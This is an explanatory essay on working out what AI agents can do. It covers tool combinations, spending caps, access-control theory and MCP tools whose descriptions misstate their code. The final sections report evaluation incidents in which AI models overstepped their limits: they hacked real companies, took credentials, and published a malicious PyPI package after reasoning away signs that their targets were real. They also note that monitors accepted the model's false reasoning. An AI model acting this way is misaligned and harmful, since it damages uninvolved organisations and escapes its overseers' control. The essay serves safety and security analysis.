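Nobody has established how much more often agents use idle access than people do. Zhang and colleagues did not give their tasks to human assistants, who also exceed instructions at times. Incident counts don't answer the question, partly because the incidents themselves are disputed. The *Financial Times* counted two AI-related disruptions at Amazon, but Amazon told GeekWire that the second took place outside AWS, and it denies that AI caused the first. Crane lists earlier failures of Cursor, but he was an angry customer who had called his lawyers. Companies that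 sell agents also have an interest in a low count, while those selling security products for agents benefit from a high one. To estimate risk from even an accurate count, we would also need to know how many tasks agents carried out without incident.

The shop's managers don't have to wait for such a figure. They should go back to the account's permissions and treat every "maybe" as something the agent can do. The older program used the service account for years and presumably did only what it was coded to do, such as cancelling an order when an employee pressed a button. That record was a reasonable basis for trusting the program, but the managers can infer very little from it about an agent that can write any command the database accepts.

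## What tools can do in combination

The shop agent's refund tool rejects any refund over £50, as described, but nothing limits the number of calls. Two hundred £50 refunds total £10,000 and take under four minutes at one call per second. If the payment service won't return more than a customer paid, the agent can spread the calls over 200 orders.

The managers may well think of £50 as the most that a customer can get out of the agent. A limit of that kind needs a running total, which the tool doesn't keep. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a similar rule for an assistant that makes payments, under which transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a cap *c* on any one day. The program that enforces the rule keeps a separate total for each recipient and day, and allows a new transfer of *v* only if

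*spent* + *v* ≤ *c*

With a daily cap of £100 per customer, the shop would block a customer's third £50 refund. The agent could still refund £100 to each of 100 customers, so the shop also needs a daily cap on total refunds. To set that cap, someone has to find out how much the shop refunds on a busy day.

### Reading and sending

Two different tools can together produce an effect that neither could produce in any number of calls. Suppose the shop adds a fourth tool that sends an email to any address, so that customers can get copies of their receipts. The lookup tool reads customer records but sends nothing. The email tool sends text but reads nothing. An agent with both can send any customer's record to anyone, and neither tool's description mentions this. (The agent could already read out one customer's record to another, but replying isn't a tool, so it doesn't appear on the list.)

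*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other programs. It confirmed by testing that 406 of the tools could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only six could do both. Someone who reviewed the tools one at a time could catch those six, but the other 400 that read data and 184 that send it can form 73,600 pairs. No deployer will install all these tools, but one pair is enough for an agent to read private data and send it out.

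Agents do combine tools in this way without an attacker. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave five models ordinary office tasks, such as exporting a database or writing a deployment script, and planted fake passwords and keys in the files, databases and web pages involved. They checked whether the agent copied any of these secrets across a boundary, for example from a web page into a local file. Some tasks required this because the user had asked for a copy of everything. In tasks that could be done without copying the secrets, such as writing a summary or a script, agents still copied them in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs, depending on the model.

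In these avoidable cases, GPT-5.4 copied secrets in 66.7% of runs that moved data from a web browser to local storage, but in none that moved data from one file to another. The researchers wrote all the tasks, and many of the copies stayed on the company's own machines, so these rates don't measure how often agents disclose data to outsiders. The figures probably undercount the copying, though, because the test checked for exact text and would miss secrets the agent had encoded or paraphrased.

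Testing tools separately would miss much of what they can do in combination. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) studied "skills", which are packaged procedures that an agent can install. In one set of tests, they paired a read-only skill that finds things with a skill that acts on them. The share of harmful trials was close to zero when the agent had one skill at a time and reached 33.6% when it had both. They counted a trial as harmful only if something had changed in the simulated environment.

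### The access matrix

A deployer would like to work out all such combinations in advance. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied a version of this problem for access rights in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They represented a computer's access rights as a table, the *access matrix*, with a row for each *subject*, such as a running program, and a column for each *object*, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of *commands* can change the matrix. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects.

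A command *leaks* a right if it enters that right in a cell that didn't contain it. A starting matrix is *unsafe* for the right if some sequence of commands leads to a leak. Leaks in this sense can be harmless, as when an owner lets a colleague read a file. To find out whether a right could reach someone who shouldn't have it, Harrison and colleagues suggest first removing trusted subjects, who could pass the right on but presumably won't.

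*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, gives an example in which Alice owns a file that nobody, including Alice, has the right to read. The only command that grants "read" requires the person granting it to own the file and to have "read" already, so nobody can ever get the right. If the command required only ownership, Alice could grant the right at once. The matrix of current rights is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to work out future rights.

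Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can determine, for every set of commands and starting matrix, whether a right can leak. Their proof uses the matrix to simulate a *Turing machine*, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine's head moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and what it does next depends on the symbol and the machine's current state. Alan Turing had shown that no procedure can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

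In the proof, each cell of the tape becomes a subject. The subject's rights over itself record the symbol in that cell, and the subject under the head has an extra right for the machine's state. Each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. If the tape holds W, X, Y and Z, and the head is on the second cell in state *q*, the matrix is:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | own | | |
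| s₂ | | X, *q* | own | |
| s₃ | | | Y | own |
| s₄ | | | | Z, end |

Suppose that the machine, on reading X in state *q*, writes Y, moves left and switches to state *p*. The matching command checks that s₁ owns s₂ and that s₂ has both X and *q* over itself. It then replaces X with Y, deletes *q*, and gives s₁ the right *p* over itself. If the head moves past the end of the tape, another command creates a new subject. The matrix therefore copies the machine step by step, and the right that stands for the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could always determine whether a right will leak could also determine whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, and no procedure can do that.

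Tripunitara and Li later corrected two other arguments in the 1976 paper, but this result stands. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) explains that a program can search for a sequence of commands that causes a leak. A thorough enough search will find such a sequence if one exists, but the search may never end if none does.

### Systems simple enough to decide

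The construction needs commands that can create subjects and check several rights at once. Some restrictions on the commands make the question decidable, but each of them rules out something that administrators want to do. The table combines results from Harrison and colleagues with two further sources, Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* and O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*:

| Restriction | Can a procedure always decide? | Cost |
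|---|---|---|
| Each command performs a single operation | Yes | No command can create a file and make its creator the owner |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, though it may be extremely slow | No new accounts or files |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, and each checks at most one right | Yes | Nobody can revoke access, and no rule can require two rights together |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, and each checks at most two rights | No | Nobody can revoke access |
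| Rights spread only by fixed "take" and "grant" rules | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system | Administrators can't write their own rules |

Harrison and colleagues considered the single-operation case "much too restricted to model interesting systems". The third and fourth rows differ only in whether a command can check two rights at once, as the command in Alice's example did.

Spending caps have a similar boundary. Ray examines whether a procedure can tell if a set of rules would ever block anything, a basic check for mistakes in the rules. A procedure can do this if the totals only go up and each rule compares one total with a fixed number, as the refund caps do. If the rules can use two totals that can go down as well as up, no procedure works in every case. A shop might want totals to go down so that a customer who returns a mistaken refund gets the allowance back.

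### Joint capabilities

A search for leaks would not find the shop's email problem. The agent has the rights to read records and send email from the start, so no new right appears in the matrix when it sends a record to a stranger. Finding this problem requires looking for a new capability that comes from combining two existing ones.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) shows why it doesn't work to draw capabilities as a graph with a dot for each capability and an arrow from one to another if having the first is enough to get the second. An agent that can read customer records and send email to any address can disclose those records to outsiders, so the graph needs a path to disclosure from at least one of those two capabilities. But a path from reading records implies that an agent could disclose them with no way to send anything, and a path from sending email implies that it could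 disclose them without being able to read them. One can add an artificial dot for having both capabilities, but then someone has to treat that dot differently from the others.

A *directed hypergraph* allows an arrow to start from several dots at once. The arrow ({*u*₁, *u*₂}, {*f*}) applies only if the agent has both *u*₁ and *u*₂. To find everything an agent can do, one starts with the capabilities it has, adds the result of every arrow whose conditions they meet, and repeats until nothing new appears. The final set is the *closure* of the starting set. With *n* capabilities and *m* arrows, each with at most *k* conditions, this takes time proportional to *n* + *mk*, so a computer can do it quickly even for a large system.

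Spera calls a set of capabilities safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities. The central theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, and the proof is the three-dot example above. The set {*u*₁} is safe because nothing follows from reading alone, and {*u*₂} is safe for the same reason, but the closure of {*u*₁, *u*₂} contains *f*. So a company that approves each tool separately can't infer that the whole set is safe. The theorem shows that combining safe tools can be dangerous, not that it usually is.

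Spera acknowledges that this mathematical fact isn't new, since logicians and security researchers have long worked with conditions that have to hold together. The closure calculation is more useful to a deployer, but it depends on some strong assumptions. Somebody must already have written down every relevant arrow and decided which capabilities to forbid. The calculation also assumes that the agent either has a capability or lacks it, and that using a capability never exhausts it. "Refund up to £50" is therefore the same dot whether the agent uses it once or 200 times, so the hypergraph can't represent the £10,000 refund, and that problem needs running totals like Ray's.

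Spera examined 900 records of agents using several tools, from two public benchmarks, to show that joint conditions matter in practice, and found at least one such condition in 42.6% of the records. An automatic rule identified many of these conditions, and planned checks on two other benchmarks are unfinished. The figure also includes ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. It is evidence that simple graphs describe many agents badly, but we can learn little from it about how often harmless tools combine into a harmful capability.

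### From the theorems to one deployment

It may still be possible to work out what the shop agent can do, despite the 1976 theorem. Harrison and colleagues pointed out that the theorem only rules out a single procedure for all systems, and that people can still prove particular systems safe. According to *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026), the textbook author Matt Bishop considers the theorem's construction deliberately artificial, with assumptions that are impractical for real systems. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a "myth" that safety is undecidable wherever owners control access to what they own. They give a procedure for one well-known scheme of this kind, and its running time grows with the cube of the input size.

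The shop's case is easier than any of these if the service account can't create other accounts or change anyone's permissions, which the managers would have to check first. Then the agent's rights never change, and the managers can read them off the database's settings. Four tools make only six pairs, and someone who knows the business could go through them in an afternoon. The main danger is that the managers will leave out an arrow. If nobody remembers that the warehouse program acts on comments in the order database, they will calculate the closure correctly and still get the wrong answer.

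This approach fails if one of the tools runs arbitrary programs, as the sales-reporting agent's Python tool does. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI assistant writes and decides whether it may run. Even when the available operations and the rules stay the same, no gatekeeper that needs checkable evidence for its approvals can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones.

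Pérez-Acle illustrates the difficulty with Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes and was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote. A short program can test the even numbers one after another and perform a forbidden action if it finds an exception. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so certifying it as safe would amount to proving the conjecture. Watching the program run can only prove that it is unsafe, because an exception could still appear after a million harmless steps.

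A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit and see what happens. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must, for some programs, take about as long as the whole time limit. These worst cases were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, and most programs that write a sales report are nothing like the Goldbach program. An agent influenced by malicious text might produce a less typical program, though, so a deployer can't assume that worst cases will be rare there.

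Predicting what a program will do is harder than preventing it from doing one particular thing. If the Python tool runs on a machine with no network connection, and no other program carries its files elsewhere, nobody has to predict whether the code would send data out. A program outside the model can also check each action just before it happens. This works well for a refund cap, because the check needs only the amount and the running totals. It is less reliable for disclosure, because the check has to recognise private data in whatever form the agent sends it. Li and colleagues tried a guard that blocked attempts to write planted secrets on the browser route. With one model, unsafe runs fell from 79.5% to 51.3%.

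An agent may also acquire tools while running, and any earlier analysis won't cover them. Spera shows that recalculating the closure after each addition takes little computation, but somebody first has to work out how the new tool combines with the old ones. Forty tools form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. If the agent writes the new tool itself, working out what the tool can do may mean judging arbitrary code, which is the problem Pérez-Acle describes.

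*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, describes a "capability ratchet", in which agents keep gaining tools and combinations of tools and almost never lose them. It calls the process effectively irreversible. That seems too strong when a company controls its own agent, because the company can delete the added tools and return to a list it has already analysed. It could also make the agent ask for approval before adding any tool, though work would then stop whenever the agent needed a new one.

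## Tool descriptions that do not match the code

To work out what an agent's tools can do together, someone has to know what each tool does, and most people learn that from its description. A developer usually writes the description separately from the code, and may misjudge what the code does, leave something out, or change the code later and forget to update the description.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a *server* is a program that offers tools, and a *host* is the application that runs the model, such as a coding assistant. A model finds out about its tools in these steps:

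1. The host's *client*, the part that handles the connection, sends the server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server returns a list. Each entry has a name and an input format, and it may also have a description and some labels.
3. The host adds the list to the model's input.
4. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request to the server, which runs the tool's code.

The model never sees the code, so its choice of tool depends mainly on how well the description matches the request, as *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) points out. The Model Context Protocol specification makes descriptions optional, so a model may have only a name and an input format to go on. It also lets a server return different lists of tools to different logins, so a manager who checks the list with an ordinary login may see fewer tools than an agent with a service account.

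Suppose the description of the shop's lookup tool is "Looks up an order", but the tool will pass any command to the database. The managers would start with the wrong belief that the tool can only look up orders, and the model would start with the same wrong information.

### Labels for read-only and destructive tools

A server can attach four optional labels, or *annotations*, to each tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether a call is safe to repeat, and whether the tool reaches outside its own environment. According to a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the defaults are deliberately cautious. A host should assume that a tool without labels can make destructive changes, isn't safe to call repeatedly, and reaches outside its own environment.

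The specification requires clients to distrust labels unless they come from a trusted server. The documentation in the Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *ToolAnnotationsSchema* adds that labels might not describe a tool accurately. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. According to their post, a company might use labels from its own servers to decide which calls need approval, but it should rely on network controls or isolated environments for guarantees.

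The post also notes that most clients trust a server once somebody has installed it. Installation is a weak reason to rely on the server's labels, and even an honest developer can label a tool wrongly.

Many tools have no labels at all, though estimates of the share vary widely:

- Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected 98,291 tools from servers that run on their providers' computers. They found no labels on 26.0% of them. A single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and labelled every one, and without that publisher the share rises to 47.2%.
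- Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found no labels on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from servers that users install on their own computers.
- In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), the share was 82.5% of 1,856 tools. Only 7% of the descriptions gave any guidance on security.

Trofimov and Novikov found that just 3.1% of tools had a label marking them as destructive, but a tool can be destructive without having the label. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the code of servers in MCP's official registry and estimated that 70% of destructive tools had neither that label nor any confirmation step of their own, with a wide 95% interval of 43% to 88%.

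The destructive label also makes little difference when present. Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits, and the label had no effect by default in 39 of them. Some of those asked the user before almost every call regardless of the label, but most never asked. A read-only label can matter more, since the code editor VS Code skips its usual confirmation prompt for tools that have one.

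Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if hosts followed the cautious defaults. They paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without anyone's approval. If every application asked for approval unless a label marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining cases are destructive tools wrongly labeled as safe. But the applications would also ask about 82.6% of the harmless tools in the sample, up from 32.5%, and users who see that many questions may stop reading them.

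### Seven kinds of inconsistency

Labels cover only four properties, and the description has to convey everything else. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often descriptions are wrong. They represent a tool as a pair (*D*, *C*), where *D* is everything the model can see, including the name and input format, and *C* is the code. Write Φ(*D*) for the functions that the description conveys and Φ(*C*) for those the code performs. Similarly, write Ψ(*D*) and Ψ(*C*) for the disclosed and actual effects on the surroundings, such as changed files. A tool is inconsistent if

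Φ(*D*) ≠ Φ(*C*) or Ψ(*C*) ⊈ Ψ(*D*)

The two conditions treat errors differently. A description has to match the functions exactly, but it may mention side effects that never happen. Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes, and illustrate them with a tool that searches files:

| Subtype | Condition | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Φ(*D*) ⊂ Φ(*C*) | Search local files by name | Searches local files and cloud storage |
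| Overclaimed functionality | Φ(*C*) ⊂ Φ(*D*) | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed functionality | Φ(*D*) and Φ(*C*) have nothing in common | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | *D* is too vague to fix Φ(*D*) | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | An undisclosed effect costs more than a set threshold | Search local files by name | Builds an index of the whole disk, then searches |
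| State mutation | An undisclosed effect changes something lasting | Search local files by name | Gives every user full access to the folder, then searches |
| Data leakage | An undisclosed effect sends sensitive data outside | Search local files by name | Searches, and uploads the search term to a remote server |

If a deployer believes exactly what the description conveys, undeclared functions, Φ(*C*) \ Φ(*D*), are hidden affordances and belong to R \ B in the notation used earlier for a deployer's errors. Overclaimed functions, Φ(*D*) \ Φ(*C*), are false affordances and belong to B \ R. A misclaimed function adds to both sets, because the tool that deletes files can do something the deployer doesn't expect and can't do the search the deployer does expect. The three undisclosed side effects are also things the system can do that its deployer doesn't know about. An ambiguous description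 doesn't fit either set, since two managers could read "process local files" and form different beliefs.

Some hidden functions in the table run without the model choosing to use them. The shop agent cancels an order only if the model writes the command, but the file tool searches the cloud on every call. Even a model that never oversteps its instructions will trigger such a function, and monitoring its requests won't reveal this because each one looks like an ordinary file search.

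### Checking 19,200 tools

Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. For each tool, their software collected the main function, the project's own functions it calls (up to three levels deep), and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compared this code with the tool's description.

The model's answer depended heavily on how the researchers put the question. They therefore asked it twice, once whether the description and code were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent. If the two answers differed, even just on the subtype, a third prompt gave the model both explanations and asked for a final verdict. The researchers tested this procedure on 400 real tools that people had checked by hand:

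| Method | Share of flagged tools that were inconsistent | Share of inconsistent tools that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Reversed question only | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The direct question alone missed over half of the inconsistent tools, while about a fifth of the tools that the reversed question flagged were consistent. Arbitration was needed for 38% of the tools.

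The 97.5% is too high for the collection as a whole. Shi and colleagues tested their software on 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed, but in the full collection it passed about eight tools for every one it flagged. Five of the 200 passed tools were inconsistent. If 2.5% of all 15,123 passed tools are also inconsistent, the software missed about 380 and correctly flagged about 1,830, so it found about 83% of the inconsistent tools. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five errors.

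In the full collection, the software flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%) as having descriptions that did not match their code. Another 11.3% had no description to check, so about one tool in five had either a flagged description or none. Among tools with a description, 11.2% were flagged, or about 13% after allowing for mismatches the software missed.

At least one inconsistent tool appeared on 775 servers (35%). Sixty percent of the cases came from 8% of the servers. On servers with several inconsistent tools, about two thirds of those tools shared the server's most common subtype of inconsistency, perhaps because a developer had repeated the same habits or copied the same template.

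Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases, and undisclosed side effects made up 24.8%. False affordances are therefore a large part of the problem, though they get less attention in writing on security. For example, one tool was described as running database queries "safely", but its code ran any command and saved the changes. Another was described as converting PDF files on the user's own computer, but it uploaded them to an outside service. Both descriptions included a limit that didn't exist, so the overclaiming also hid something the tools could do. A deployer might have chosen either tool because of that limit.

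### A random draw from the registry

Unlike Shi and colleagues, who only read the code, Afsar tested whether servers would start and didn't examine their code. He drew 400 at random from the 7,258 active registry entries that install through npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages, and run on the user's own computer. He tried to start each server once, without repairing anything or supplying passwords, and counted the attempt as a success if the server completed the *handshake*, an opening exchange in which client and server agree on a protocol version.

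Only 195 of the 400 servers (48.8%) started. Another 53 needed credentials, two had unavailable packages, and 150 failed. Afsar's software had started 16 of the 24 servers in a hand-picked set of well-known ones. A registry entry can therefore be a false affordance, though a deployer who installs a server that won't start will probably notice quickly.

Afsar treats 48.8% as a lower bound because a second attempt might have started a few more servers. His test may also have excluded some working servers by requiring a handshake. The July 2026 version of the protocol removed the handshake, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), and Afsar drew his sample in August, so a server that supported only the new version could have failed even though it worked. There were probably few such servers so soon after the change, because almost all the servers that answered used a version from June 2025.

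Only seven of the 2,766 tools on the working servers lacked a description, compared with 11.3% of the tools Shi and colleagues examined. The programming language may explain much of the difference. MCP's Python kit can take a tool's description from a comment at the start of its function, and developers who don't know this may leave the comment out. Afsar's sample also excluded servers that didn't start, many of which may be abandoned projects.

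Afsar then compared these descriptions with those in two *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks for measuring how well models choose and call tools. After removing exact copies, he found that 2.8% of the real tools had a name and description that closely resembled another tool's, compared with 16.7% in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and 0.3% in UltraTool. In the Berkeley set, nearly all the similar tools belonged to different tasks. The similar real tools always came from the same server, which might have one tool to list records and another to fetch a single record.

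A model that uses a real server may therefore have to choose between similar tools, while similar tools in the Berkeley set mostly appear in separate tasks. A benchmark score may therefore not predict how often an agent chooses the right tool in a particular deployment. Afsar didn't test any models, so his comparison can't show whether benchmark scores are too high or too low. His measure also compares wording rather than meaning, so it would miss two tools that do the same thing but are described differently.

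### The model as judge

The 96% in the test by Shi and colleagues measures the model's agreement with people who had read the same descriptions and code. Neither the people nor the model had watched the tools run. In *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), Zha, Li and colleagues used a language model and other software to search MCP servers for security flaws, then had analysts try to reproduce a sample of the reported effects in an isolated environment. The analysts confirmed 124 of 150 (83%). That rate doesn't carry over to wrong descriptions, which are a different problem, but it shows that a plausible reading of code can fail when somebody runs it.

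The model also has to judge how much detail a description should include. Few people would expect a weather tool's description to mention that the tool writes to a log, but they might if the log records which cities each user asks about. Shi and colleagues tested their software on artificial examples they wrote for each subtype. It caught 26 of 40 ambiguous descriptions and at least 38 of 40 in every other subtype. Yao and colleagues studied a related question, whether a tool is destructive. Whenever their models and human reviewers disagreed, the models had called an action destructive that the reviewers considered reversible or harmless.

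Whether a tool's description is true can depend on the host application as well as the tool's code. Shi and colleagues found a tool for placing orders on a currency exchange whose description said the user would have to approve each order. The code sent orders immediately, so they counted the description as false. The developer may have expected the host to ask for approval. Yao and colleagues describe a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default because its developers expect hosts to provide one. The exchange tool's description would be true on a host that asks before every call, but false on most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined.

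### Counting servers and counting use

Shi and colleagues weight every tool equally, however many companies use it. Some of their 775 servers with inconsistent tools may never start, like many in Afsar's sample, in which case they can't mislead anyone. But one wrong description on a popular server could affect more agents than hundreds on abandoned ones. The 35% therefore isn't the chance that a company's next server will have an inconsistent tool. To estimate that chance, researchers would need to know which servers companies install and which tools their agents call.

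Popular servers may not have better descriptions either. Yao and colleagues found that, in the 200 registry projects with the most GitHub stars, 43% of the destructive tools their software flagged had neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step, compared with 34% in the other projects. Stars are only a rough measure of use, and missing labels are different from wrong descriptions, but this result doesn't support the idea that popular projects take more care.

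The figures also count each inconsistency as one case, regardless of how much harm it could do. One flagged tool had the description "process some data" but only put its two inputs into a fixed sentence. Another was supposed to repeat a message back to the user but added a secret key to the reply.

### Generated descriptions and checks at registration

Shi and colleagues want developers to update descriptions whenever they change the code, and suggest that software could help generate them. A generator that works from the code should reduce overclaiming, the most common subtype, because the code won't contain functions that a developer planned but never wrote. But it would share the problems of using a model as judge, and it couldn't describe what happens in other programs. For example, the shop's refund tool sends a request to the payment service. A generated description might read "Refunds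 up to £50 on an order", which matches the code, but the payment service would still reject a refund to a gift card.

For the lookup tool, a generator might write "Runs a database command and returns the result". This would alert any manager who read it, but they wouldn't learn from it that the tool can cancel orders, because that depends on the service account's permissions. The model would also receive the new description, and might start writing other commands because of it. The shop would do better to change the code so that the tool accepts only an order number, which would make the old description much more accurate.

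Shi and colleagues also propose that registries check descriptions before listing a tool and refuse clear mismatches. This would protect deployers who never look at code, but a registry can check only the code it has. Of the 24,135 servers that Afsar counted in the official registry in August 2026, 49.7% were available only as services on somebody else's computers, up from 42.6% five weeks earlier. Their operators could submit code for checking, but the registry couldn't easily tell whether the service ran that code. The check also wouldn't cover a company's private servers, and a tool can change after passing it.

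Checking software may also fail to find some of the tools. Yao and colleagues listed every tool in 40 projects and found 319 destructive ones. Their own software had failed to find 131 of these, often because developers had registered them in unusual ways. Shi and colleagues' software recognises four common ways of registering a Python tool. It doesn't follow calls into outside libraries, so a developer who wanted to deceive a registry could put the undeclared function in one.

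A deployer with only a few tools can test them directly. The shop could copy its database with the same account permissions, send the lookup tool a command that changes an order, and see whether the order changes. This would test the code and the permissions together, which neither a generated description nor a registry check does. Testing works less well for a tool that runs on another company's computers. The shop could compare the tool's results with its description, but it couldn't see whether the other company had kept a copy of the shop's customer data.

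## Network access the operators did not know about

A deployer who knows exactly what each tool does can still be wrong about the machine that runs it. For example, whether the sales-reporting agent could send email depended on its machine's network connection. In 2026 several AI companies learned that they had been wrong about network connections while testing their own models' hacking skills. The companies were both deployers and providers in these tests, and their mistakes affected organisations that were not involved.

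Companies run such tests, or *evaluations*, in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that should have no contact with outside systems. Many use a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model usually runs without the safeguards of the released product, because evaluators want to measure its full ability, so it is very important that the sandbox is closed.

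### An open connection at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises the company ran with Irregular, a security firm that builds tests for AI developers. Anthropic told its model, Claude, in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection until late July.

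Anthropic began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. It examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and by the next day it had found six in which Claude entered the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Each incident involved a different model, and the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

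Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs of an exercise. The fictional target shared its name with the company's website, which the model found online when it had trouble reaching the simulated target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, though in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise anyway. Recognizing that the company was real did not make it stop in any of the runs.

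Claude Mythos 5 found a document in the simulation that told employees to install a Python package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later dismissed this concern, partly because it didn't recognise the (genuine) authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.

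The third model was an internal research prototype. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine it had entered belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) added a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The July review had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, so Anthropic was still partly wrong about which tests were online while it was investigating that question. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what models wrote and did, and found no other case as serious. The total is now seven runs by four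 models.

The transcripts, like the shop agent's 40,000 conversations, were weak evidence of what the system could do. The problem appeared in six of 141,006 runs, so a reviewer would have had to read about 55,000 at random for a 95% chance of seeing one. But in the Opus 4.7 exercise, the machine had a direct internet connection whether or not the model used it. A short program that tried to load an outside web page would have revealed this on the first attempt.

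### How the operators' belief became the model's

An agent can learn things its operators don't know, as the shop agent might from a database's error message. Claude also had evidence of network access its operators didn't know about, because real websites kept responding to its requests. But the prompt had said there was no internet, which implied that anything resembling the internet was part of the simulation and that attacking it was part of the exercise. This explanation wasn't absurd, because designers of these exercises often include realistic detail.

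The same thing could happen to the shop. Suppose the managers test their agent on what they believe is a copy of the order database, and tell it in the prompt that this is a test and no customer will be affected. If the connection still leads to the live database, the agent may issue refunds more freely than usual, and real customers will receive them.

Anthropic's researchers tested how far Mythos 5's reading of the evidence depended on the preceding context. They showed the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. Anthropic reports that the copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to have come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly called the evidence real in about 1% of its steps. It described the evidence as simulated in 72% and did not address the question in the rest. The copies saw neither the prompt nor the model's earlier reasoning,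 so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

The researchers also restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the package, and changed the evidence. Signs that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model did not always abandon its original route until the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of cases. This suggests that the false belief was not the whole cause, since weakening it should otherwise have changed the model's actions sooner.

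Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that the company was real but assumed that the attack was authorised, because the company had the right name and the exercise machine could reach it. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was not authorised.

A model's false belief can also pass to the software that checks the model. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or reckless behaviour. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

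According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the claim is false and gives the model no reason to stay offline, but the instruction still applies. An instruction can become less effective over a long run, though. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier.

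### One contractor and four companies

Irregular worked for several AI developers, so its mistake also affected developers other than Anthropic. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm chose a company name for one exercise without noticing that a little-known real domain already used it. The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data. Irregular gave the models the target's name and internal addresses. In the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they targeted the real domain.

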